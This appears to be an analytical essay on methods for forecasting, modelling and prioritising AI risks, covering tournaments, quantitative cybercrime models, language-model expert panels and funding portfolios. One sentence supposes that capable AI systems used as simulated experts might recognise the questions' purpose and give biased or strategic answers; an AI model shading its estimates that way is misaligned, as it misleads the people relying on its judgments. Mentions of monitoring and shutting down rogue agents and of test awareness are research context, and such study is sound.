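*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. One remedy is to ask early-warning questions, which resolve soon and whose answers would change people's estimates of a later catastrophe.

A good forecasting question needs an uncertain answer as well as important consequences. Suppose someone gives an AI takeover a 5% chance. A dramatic warning sign has a 2% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast to 50%, while its absence would lower it to about 4.1%. A milder sign has a 40% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast to 8%, while its absence would lower it to 3%. The dramatic sign moves the forecast by 1.8 percentage points on average and the milder one by 2.4, so whether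 the milder sign will appear is the better question by this measure.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute used experts' conditional forecasts to build chains of such questions about AI risk, and found these questions more informative than those already on forecasting platforms. But the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration had only a small effect, which suggests that even well-chosen questions may leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

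Conditional forecasts can also help people decide what to do. In the biological study, the median expert thought that safeguards on AI models combined with checks on synthetic DNA orders would cut the annual risk from 1.5% to about 0.4%. But conditional forecasts don't necessarily describe cause and effect. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow its victory without the party having caused it. Similarly, a virology test result might raise someone's estimate of biological risk partly because it suggests that AI is advancing quickly in other ways.

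Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts of unlikely events. The XPT's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. When they later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Experts and superforecasters may be less affected, but nobody appears to have tested this. Organisers could do so by giving each format to half of their experts.

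LEAP has had a problem with wording too. In one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. If everyone is sure that 23% of panellists will call progress rapid, that doesn't mean there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

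### A tournament for many AI risks

The XPT treated AI as one risk among several, and the biological study covered a single AI risk. Saeri and colleagues also found few earlier surveys that systematically compared AI risks with each other. As of December 2026, no forecasting tournament appears to have done so.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed what may be the closest result, a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025. Participants forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in four areas. The median forecasts were 65% for model autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for persuasion and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and raised the other three ratings, including the one that forecasters had considered least likely to rise. On those three questions, the median forecasts had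 an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and the ratings depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on the models. But the survey shows that people can make checkable forecasts about several AI risks at once.

Forecasters in a larger tournament could estimate the chance that each of the 24 risks from the Delphi study causes at least, say, 1,000, a million or 100 million deaths by a given date. Losses of money and political freedom would need their own thresholds. Each risk would also need a few early-warning questions that could be answered within a year.

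AI forecasters could make it practical to ask so many questions. Alexander writes that they now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, though the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so a tournament that used them would need to score their forecasts about AI separately before giving those forecasts much weight.

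## Does modelling each risk step by step improve on rating it whole?

Most forecasters in these tournaments gave a single probability for a whole catastrophe. A step-by-step model calculates the risk from estimates of smaller quantities, such as how many criminal groups would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios and estimates are both needed, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture and scenarios alone can't support real trade-offs. Splitting a risk into steps makes the reasoning behind an estimate much easier to check, but there is little evidence so far that the results are more accurate than direct estimates. Step-by-step models are also better suited to following one risk over time than to ranking risks of different kinds.

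### From a scenario to a range of losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In cybercrime, the researchers' lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible and representative.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product of several steps, each of which assumes that the previous one succeeded.
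3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Match each factor to a measured AI capability, usually performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them, which gives a distribution of annual losses.

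With invented numbers and no ranges, a model might look like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so an analyst can work out how much each factor contributes to the increase. The higher chance of success accounts for about 37% of it (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 3.6), and the extra groups for about 14%. Someone who finds $72 million implausible can say which number they think is wrong, which isn't possible with a rating of "severe".

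Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The cybersecurity expert who reviewed the model objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer in a field with many past cases to compare against.

Dividing a risk into finer steps does not always improve the estimate. An expert judging whether a state could break into a network can draw on everything they know about such attacks, whereas a list of specific routes will leave some out. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

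### Nine models of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They compared a world without AI to one where attackers have AI as good as the best systems of October 2025, and to one where attackers' AI can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

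AI at the 2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the losses further.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the expected loss. Part of the explanation was a belief that unreliable AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But the method of calculation also contributed. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

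mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

Suppose the three values without AI are 10, 20 and 90, with a mean of 30. An estimator who thinks AI helps attackers slightly might raise the most likely value to 22 but narrow the limits to 15 and 29, which gives a mean of 22. The expected number of attacks then falls by 27%, even though the estimator thought AI would help attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the narrower ranges in their study had this kind of effect.

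Those narrow ranges came from a language model. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each may have had to make about 50 estimates per round (ten factors at five levels of AI capability). For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

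Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two panels' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. A ranking that used human estimates for this scenario and simulated ones for the rest could therefore place it far too high or too low just because its estimates came from a different panel. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

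### The IDEA protocol

The human panel followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then discuss everyone's answers and reasons and give a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, unlike those on many Delphi panels.

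For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. One expert might be 60% sure of a range and another 90% sure, and analysts can allow for this difference when they turn the answers into distributions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, notes that organisers can run the process remotely and on the modest budgets typical of conservation work.

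Some evidence suggests that the protocol works. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that IDEA led to accurate predictions of which scientific findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments.

These results support using IDEA for individual estimates, but they don't show that multiplying ten such estimates gives a better total than asking experts for the total directly. The ransomware panel also made basic mistakes. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

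A direct test would ask half of a panel to estimate each factor and the other half to estimate only the total, on a question whose answer will soon be known. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for AI risks.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five factors, and each estimate may be up to three times too high or too low. If all five are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

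Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out. If the 90% range for each estimate is a factor of three either way, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, either way. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the range for the total widens to a factor of about 70 either way.

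Correlated errors are likely with AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current models still treat their factors as independent, partly because the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. The cyber models partly address this by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. This doesn't help if the whole panel is wrong in the same direction.

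Splitting a risk improves accuracy only if the parts are much easier to estimate than the whole. If experts can estimate a total directly to within a factor of ten, then to do better by multiplying five independent estimates, they would have to get each one right to within a factor of about 2.8. That may be realistic for the number of ransomware groups, which investigators can partly track, but it seems very optimistic for each step of an AI takeover.

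Wide ranges also make it hard to rank risks. Suppose the 90% range for each of two risks extends a factor of 12 either side of its central estimate. If one central estimate is three times the other, the risk with the higher estimate has only about a 70% chance of being the larger one. If it is ten times the other, the chance is about 86%.

A similar problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a part of one such argument that has seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%.

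Rare, very large losses cause a different kind of error. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate about $1 million, and the range they give around it may not include the true average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

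### Language models as panellists

Experts can need up to a month of part-time work to complete one cyber model, so a faster substitute would be very useful. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels in which a language model plays five experts with different backgrounds. Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study.

In the first set of tests, the panels predicted how well AI systems had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid one result at a time and showed the panel the others. With the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other results. The predictions were also well calibrated. When the researchers grouped similar predictions, predicted and actual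 success rates differed by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 points.

The ranges were much less reliable. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A risk model needs dependable ranges as well as good central estimates, because the ranges determine how uncertain the total is.

The panels also relied heavily on the identity of the AI systems they were judging. When the researchers concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks, and describing the benchmark alone hardly helped. So the test mostly shows that language models can identify which AI systems are strong, and provides little evidence about whether they can estimate how many criminals will use those systems or how much victims will lose.

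Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Study | Where the panels agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers with AI help develop working malware | GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one human panel on average | Claude Opus 4.1 was 13 points from the same panel |
| Ransomware attacks on smaller businesses | Most probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts |
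| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | The range of estimates widened with time and warming | For 2050 with high warming, the models' medians were about half the humans' |

In the malware study, two human panels answered the same questions, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. Language models can therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least on some questions. But this is a low standard, since at least one of the human panels must have been quite inaccurate.

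In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates of ransom payments were too low at first. The instructions gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000), and most simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question asked only about the payment. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6% of the human median. Ambiguous questions are much easier to find and fix with a simulated panel than with a human one.

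But the five simulated experts were not very independent. In the ransomware study, first-round answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw each other's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser who wants a range of opinion should therefore use several models rather than more personas on one model.

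Using several language models requires deciding how much to trust each one. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea of weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. They weighted each model in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model that typically gives the correct answer a probability of 80% therefore gets twice the weight of one that gives it 40%. Cooke's own formula can produce much larger differences.

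On a difficult multiple-choice test, a weighted panel of seven models of mixed quality answered 87.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for an equally weighted panel. The best single model scored 88.0% but made almost twice as many confident mistakes as the weighted panel. With three similarly strong models, weighting added at most two points. Weighting seems most useful for reducing the influence of a weak model. As with human experts, though, skill on seed questions may not carry over to estimating the harm from crimes nobody has committed yet.

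### Few experts, few checks and missing scenarios

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the problems that risk modellers still have to solve. Murray co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from the people who developed the method.

Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons to give useful estimates. Superforecasters might help, but the participants doubted that superforecasters could judge highly technical steps. Simulated experts are easier to obtain, but using them means asking AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions, which could make their answers biased or even strategic.

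Checking the results is harder still, because the catastrophes have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by comparing an estimate with a trial in which some novices have AI help and others don't. Security companies could also check one cyber model's prediction that each criminal group will carry out many more attacks combining data theft with ransomware once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Such a rise would be some evidence for the model, although it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes in crime.

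Missing scenarios may be the most serious problem for ranking. A model counts only the harms that someone thought to include, so several workshop participants saw current results as lower bounds. Suppose the modelled scenarios for risk A add up to $2 billion a year and cover 80% of its true expected loss, while those for risk B add up to $1 billion and cover 20%. A would look twice as large as B, but its true expected loss would be $2.5 billion a year, half of B's $5 billion.

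Step-by-step models probably cover familiar risks more fully than unfamiliar ones. Cybersecurity has a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. A ranking based on today's risk models would therefore tend to understate the least familiar risks.

### One risk over time, or many risks at once

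Many of these errors matter less when a model is used to compare the same risk at different times. If this year's and last year's estimates both assume a third of the true number of criminal groups, the ratio between the two years is still correct. Missing scenarios also cancel out if they grow at the same rate as the ones in the model. The same applies to comparing a risk with and without a particular safeguard.

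Even then, the modellers have to keep the model up to date. The cyber models leave out how defenders respond to AI-assisted attacks, so they may overstate the growth in losses if defences improve. Once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if they become more dangerous, so the modellers need a harder test and new estimates from experts.

Comparing similar risks is a reasonable next step. Two kinds of ransomware attack can be measured in the same unit, assessed by the same panel and broken into many of the same steps, so some errors will affect both equally. Comparing cybercrime with biological weapons would require different experts and scenarios, and a way to weigh dollars against deaths. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline for comparison. Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cybercrime and do not claim that it works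 for harms such as bias or job losses, so it could not yet rank all 24 risks in the Delphi study.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and seeing where they agree. To rank risks this way, independent teams could each model the same few risks, use the same unit of harm, and state which scenarios they left out. If the teams' totals differed but their rankings matched, that ranking would deserve more confidence than one from a single model.

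## Does the most dangerous risk deserve the most work?

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of dangers would not show where to put people and money, because the smaller risk can be the better one to work on, as fraud was in the opening example. If a research team could lower either an expected harm of 100 by 1% or an expected harm of 20 by 20%, the first option would prevent 1 unit of harm and the second would prevent 4.

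Ranking by size gives the right order if a unit of work cuts every risk by the same percentage. It also does fairly well if risks differ much more in size than in tractability. If one risk is 1,000 times as large as another, work on the smaller one is the better choice only if it achieves a percentage cut more than 1,000 times as large. But the top five risks in the Delphi study are so close in size that tractability could easily determine which of them to work on first.

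Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked perceived danger and did not ask how easily each risk could be reduced. They propose a separate Delphi study of how well possible safeguards would work. They also point out that one safeguard on an AI model, such as filtering its inputs, can reduce several risks at once. A funder working down a list of risks could easily miss this. A safeguard that removes 2 units of harm from each of six risks does more good than one that removes 10 units from the top risk.

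### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement often compare problems by multiplying three factors:

harm prevented per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- **Importance** is the harm prevented for each percent of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in funding. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers the third factor.
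- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the problem's total funding.

Suppose risk A has an expected loss of $10 billion and $100 million of funding, while risk B has an expected loss of $2 billion and $10 million of funding. For both, each 1% increase in funding would prevent 0.05% of the expected loss. An extra $1 million raises A's funding by 1% and prevents $5 million of losses. The same amount raises B's funding by 10% and prevents $10 million of losses. The extra money therefore prevents twice as much loss when spent on B, even though B's expected loss is a fifth of A's.

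A common criticism is that the formula is true by definition, since the percentages cancel out and leave harm prevented per dollar. The formula helps only if the three factors are easier to estimate than their product. Another criticism is that low funding makes a problem more promising only if returns diminish as funding grows. If useful experiments require a $20 million laboratory, the first $1 million may achieve nothing. A problem may also have little funding because others have looked for a way to make progress and found none. And funders pay for particular projects, so an excellent project in a crowded field can be better than an average one in a neglected field.

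Neglectedness is hard to measure. In a typical argument, *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* estimates that about 120 people have worked on significantly advancing the field with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers, and concludes that more people should. *Whose Safety?* (2026) looks more broadly at AI safety, using 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 72% are on interpretability (studying how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or alignment training, and only 0.4% audit an AI system. This suggests that audits are neglected, but counting papers leaves out the unpublished work of companies and governments. Paris Peace Forum (2026), after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries, describes today's investments as made in a "fog".

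The value of extra work also depends on what is in short supply. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes the view that the field lacks talent more than funding, in which case extra grants may mostly fund competition for the same people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that extra computing power for safety research also achieves relatively little when much of the progress happens without it.

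### Projects that overlap

Even if a funder knows how much good each project would do alone, picking the best ones can waste money. Cox (2009) argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that funding projects in order of their scores until the money runs out fails to achieve the greatest benefit when the projects' uncertain risk reductions are correlated. The paper compared this method with choosing the set of projects that does the most good together. The criticism covers scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards, software flaws and business risks.

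Overlap between projects is the easiest case to see. Suppose a funder can afford two of three projects against AI-assisted biological attacks. Project X trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and would remove 10 units of harm. Project Y adds a filter that blocks such requests and would remove 9 units, but X would also remove 8 of those. Project Z screens orders for synthetic DNA and would remove 6 units that neither X nor Y would.

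| Pair | Sum of separate scores | Harm actually removed |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 19 | 11 |
| X and Z | 16 | 16 |
| Y and Z | 15 | 15 |

A funder who follows the list would choose X and Y, although X and Z would remove nearly 50% more harm. One remedy is to rescore the remaining projects after each choice. Once the funder has chosen X, adding Y would remove only 1 more unit of harm, while adding Z would remove 6.

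Rescoring can still miss projects that are much more effective together. Suppose a system for detecting rogue AI agents and a system for shutting them down each remove 1 unit alone, but 20 together. The funder would still pick X and then Z, for a total of 16.

Correlation between projects can also matter when their benefits add up. Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of removing 10 units, but both rely on the same untested assumption, so they succeed or fail together. On average they remove 10 units, with a 50% chance of removing nothing. Replacing one of them with an independent project that has a 50% chance of removing 9 units lowers the average to 9.5 but also lowers the chance of removing nothing to 25%. Someone who cares only about the average would keep the original pair, so the case for diversifying depends on wanting to avoid the worst outcomes, which is a reasonable aim when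 the risk is a catastrophe.

Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, consider a simple list good enough when projects affect each other only by competing for money. The funder can then rank them by benefit per dollar. But this ranking can pick the wrong projects when some are large relative to the budget. With a $10 million budget, a $6 million project that removes 12 units of risk ranks above two $5 million projects that remove 9 each. Funding the first leaves too little for either of the others, which together would remove 18.

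Choosing projects jointly takes much more information. To choose ten projects out of 24, experts would first have to estimate the overlap between each of the 276 pairs. A computer could then quickly compare the roughly two million possible combinations. A more practical approach is to group projects that work in similar ways and ask experts about overlaps only within each group.

### Attackers who change their plans

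Deliberate attacks add another complication, because attackers can respond to defences. American security agencies have estimated the risk of terrorism by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, object that attackers may know things that analysts don't. Attackers may even use the analysts' estimates to choose a target, which can make the estimates less accurate than random guesses. Suppose analysts give a 90% chance that the next attack will hit a power grid, and the government protects the grid. If the attackers notice and hit a hospital instead, the forecast for the grid has a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

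Attackers' ability to switch routes also affects how to divide a budget. Suppose attackers can cause 100 units of damage by route A or 80 by route B, and defenders can afford to remove 50 units in total. If the defenders spend everything on A, the more dangerous route, its damage falls to 50, but the attackers switch to B and cause 80, so the defence prevents only 20. If the defenders instead take 35 off A and 15 off B, both routes allow 65, and the defence prevents 35.

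Ezell objected that Brown and Cox's toy examples don't prove their preferred methods would scale up to terrorism. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the problem occurs. It occurs only if attackers notice a defence and can easily switch. Criminals can often move quickly from well-protected software to an easier target, whereas a group that has spent years on one biological weapon can't easily start again. A chatbot's accidental errors don't respond to defences at all. Organisers could therefore ask experts how much damage each route to misuse allows now, and then where attackers would go if defenders blocked it.

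### When to study a risk first

Sometimes the best use of money is to find out more. Economists measure the value of information by how much it would improve a decision, on average.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes. The first would certainly remove 4 units of harm. The second addresses a poorly understood risk. There is a 30% chance that the risk is serious, in which case the programme would remove 20 units, and a 70% chance that it would remove nothing. The second programme would remove 6 units on average, so without more information the funder should choose it.

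Suppose a study could first show whether the risk is serious. The funder would then choose the second programme if it is and the first if it isn't. The average benefit would rise to 8.8 units (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4), which is 2.8 more than without the study. The study would be worth doing as long as its cost and the delay reduced the benefit of the chosen programme by no more than about 32%.

Real studies are less reliable. If this one gave the right answer 80% of the time, the average would be about 7.3 units, and the study would be worth 1.3 units. If it were right less than about 63% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the funder should choose the second programme whatever the result. A study is also worthless if its result arrives too late to act on.

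Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed more about the severity of some risks without historical precedents, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. This disagreement is a reason to study these risks, but not a sufficient one. Organisers should also ask what result would lead a funder to move money, and how likely a study is to produce that result.

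### Experts who ranked research

A few groups have asked experts to set priorities for safety work itself. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

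Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic harm. The second was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a "promise" score.

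| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 41 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |

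Controlling access to models ties for third on importance but ranks 44th on promise. So tractability can change priorities a great deal, at least in experts' opinion. Many of the top areas involve measuring or predicting dangers rather than preventing them directly, which suggests that respondents valued information highly.

However, the exact order could easily have been different. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues scored only the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions, which excluded every area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They had also told respondents that the answers would help guide funders, which gave experts a reason to rate their own fields highly. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't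 check whether this happened. They ask readers to treat the results as directional, but IAPS cited the survey when it recommended goals for the US government's 2025 AI research plan.

The scores also apply only to a particular budget. Protecting models from theft may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so $10 million would achieve little, but a government could pay for the whole project. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments fund important areas that score poorly on tractability. A funder with a much larger budget would need to reassess tractability for that amount.

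In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) made separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. They interviewed senior experts, and then 14 people scored possible priorities at a workshop. Seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score weighs importance against the effort required and the work already under way, so it covers all three parts of the effective altruists' formula.

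Only two priorities appear in both the top ten for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness: sharing information about security incidents and managing the risks of AI agents. Neither list includes the other's top entry. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, and an online collection of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

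The deterrence strategy may still be worth funding, since a government would have nearly all of its budget left after paying for a website. Cost-effectiveness is a good guide to what to do first, but the cheapest projects can't use much money or reduce the risk much.

Conflicts of interest are also a concern. Irregular, a security company that helped design the study, sells red-teaming, and standards for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, a research organisation that also worked on the study, had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the method or recommendations. Publishing each participant's scores and employer would let readers check for such influence themselves.

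The Singapore Consensus began in 2025 as an international agreement on research priorities, and O'Brien and colleagues note that it did not try to rank them. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the organisers drafted the text from existing reports and revised it after several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting in May 2026.

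The new edition divides research into four areas: risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience, which was not a separate area in 2025. After the past year's events, it lists some topics as critical, including misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested. But it gives no scores or budget shares. Leaving these out makes broad agreement easier, since participants can support a long list without agreeing on what to cut, but funders then have to decide what to cut, which is the hardest choice.

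Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For sexual abuse images made with AI, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. In such cases, an extra dollar may prevent more harm by helping companies adopt known methods than by funding new research. Rankings limited to research can't show this, so organisers should include adoption and enforcement among the options.

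### The case for ranking dangers anyway

A simple danger ranking is still useful for some purposes because it is easy to produce and people outside the field can understand it. The NC State ERM Initiative's *A Simpler Way to Assess Risks?* presents forced ranking, in which people put risks directly in order, as a practical alternative to complex scoring systems. Rozell attributes the popularity of qualitative rankings to their simplicity, but prefers simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgment.

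The size of a risk also matters for decisions other than funding. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce might be a reason to restrict an AI system's use or pause development. The difficulty of reducing a risk would then favor stronger limits, even though it makes a research grant less attractive. A danger ranking can help regulators decide which risks to examine first.

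Estimates of tractability could also be so poor that using them makes the ranking worse. Suppose tractability typically varies between risks by a factor of 3 either way, but experts' estimates of it are typically wrong by a factor of 10 either way. If the errors are independent, multiplying size by these estimates adds more error than it removes, so the estimates should get less weight. The best weight in this case is about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a risk estimated to be ten times as tractable as another should be treated as about 1.5 times as tractable (10^0.19).

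In the IAPS survey, experts disagreed about tractability roughly as much as about importance. For the ten areas with the most disagreement, the average variance was 2.1 for both, about what it would be if answers were spread evenly from 1 to 5. For the five areas with the most agreement, it was about 0.4 for both. Experts could agree and still be wrong, but these figures give no reason to trust their judgments of importance more than their judgments of tractability.

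Tractability estimates are also easier to check than risk estimates. A funder can find out within two years whether $10 million led to measurable progress, but there is no comparably quick way to tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% or 20%. For a fair check, the funder should define progress before awarding the money and have independent reviewers judge the results. The funder would still have to estimate how much that progress reduces the risk, but it would learn which experts can predict whether research will succeed.
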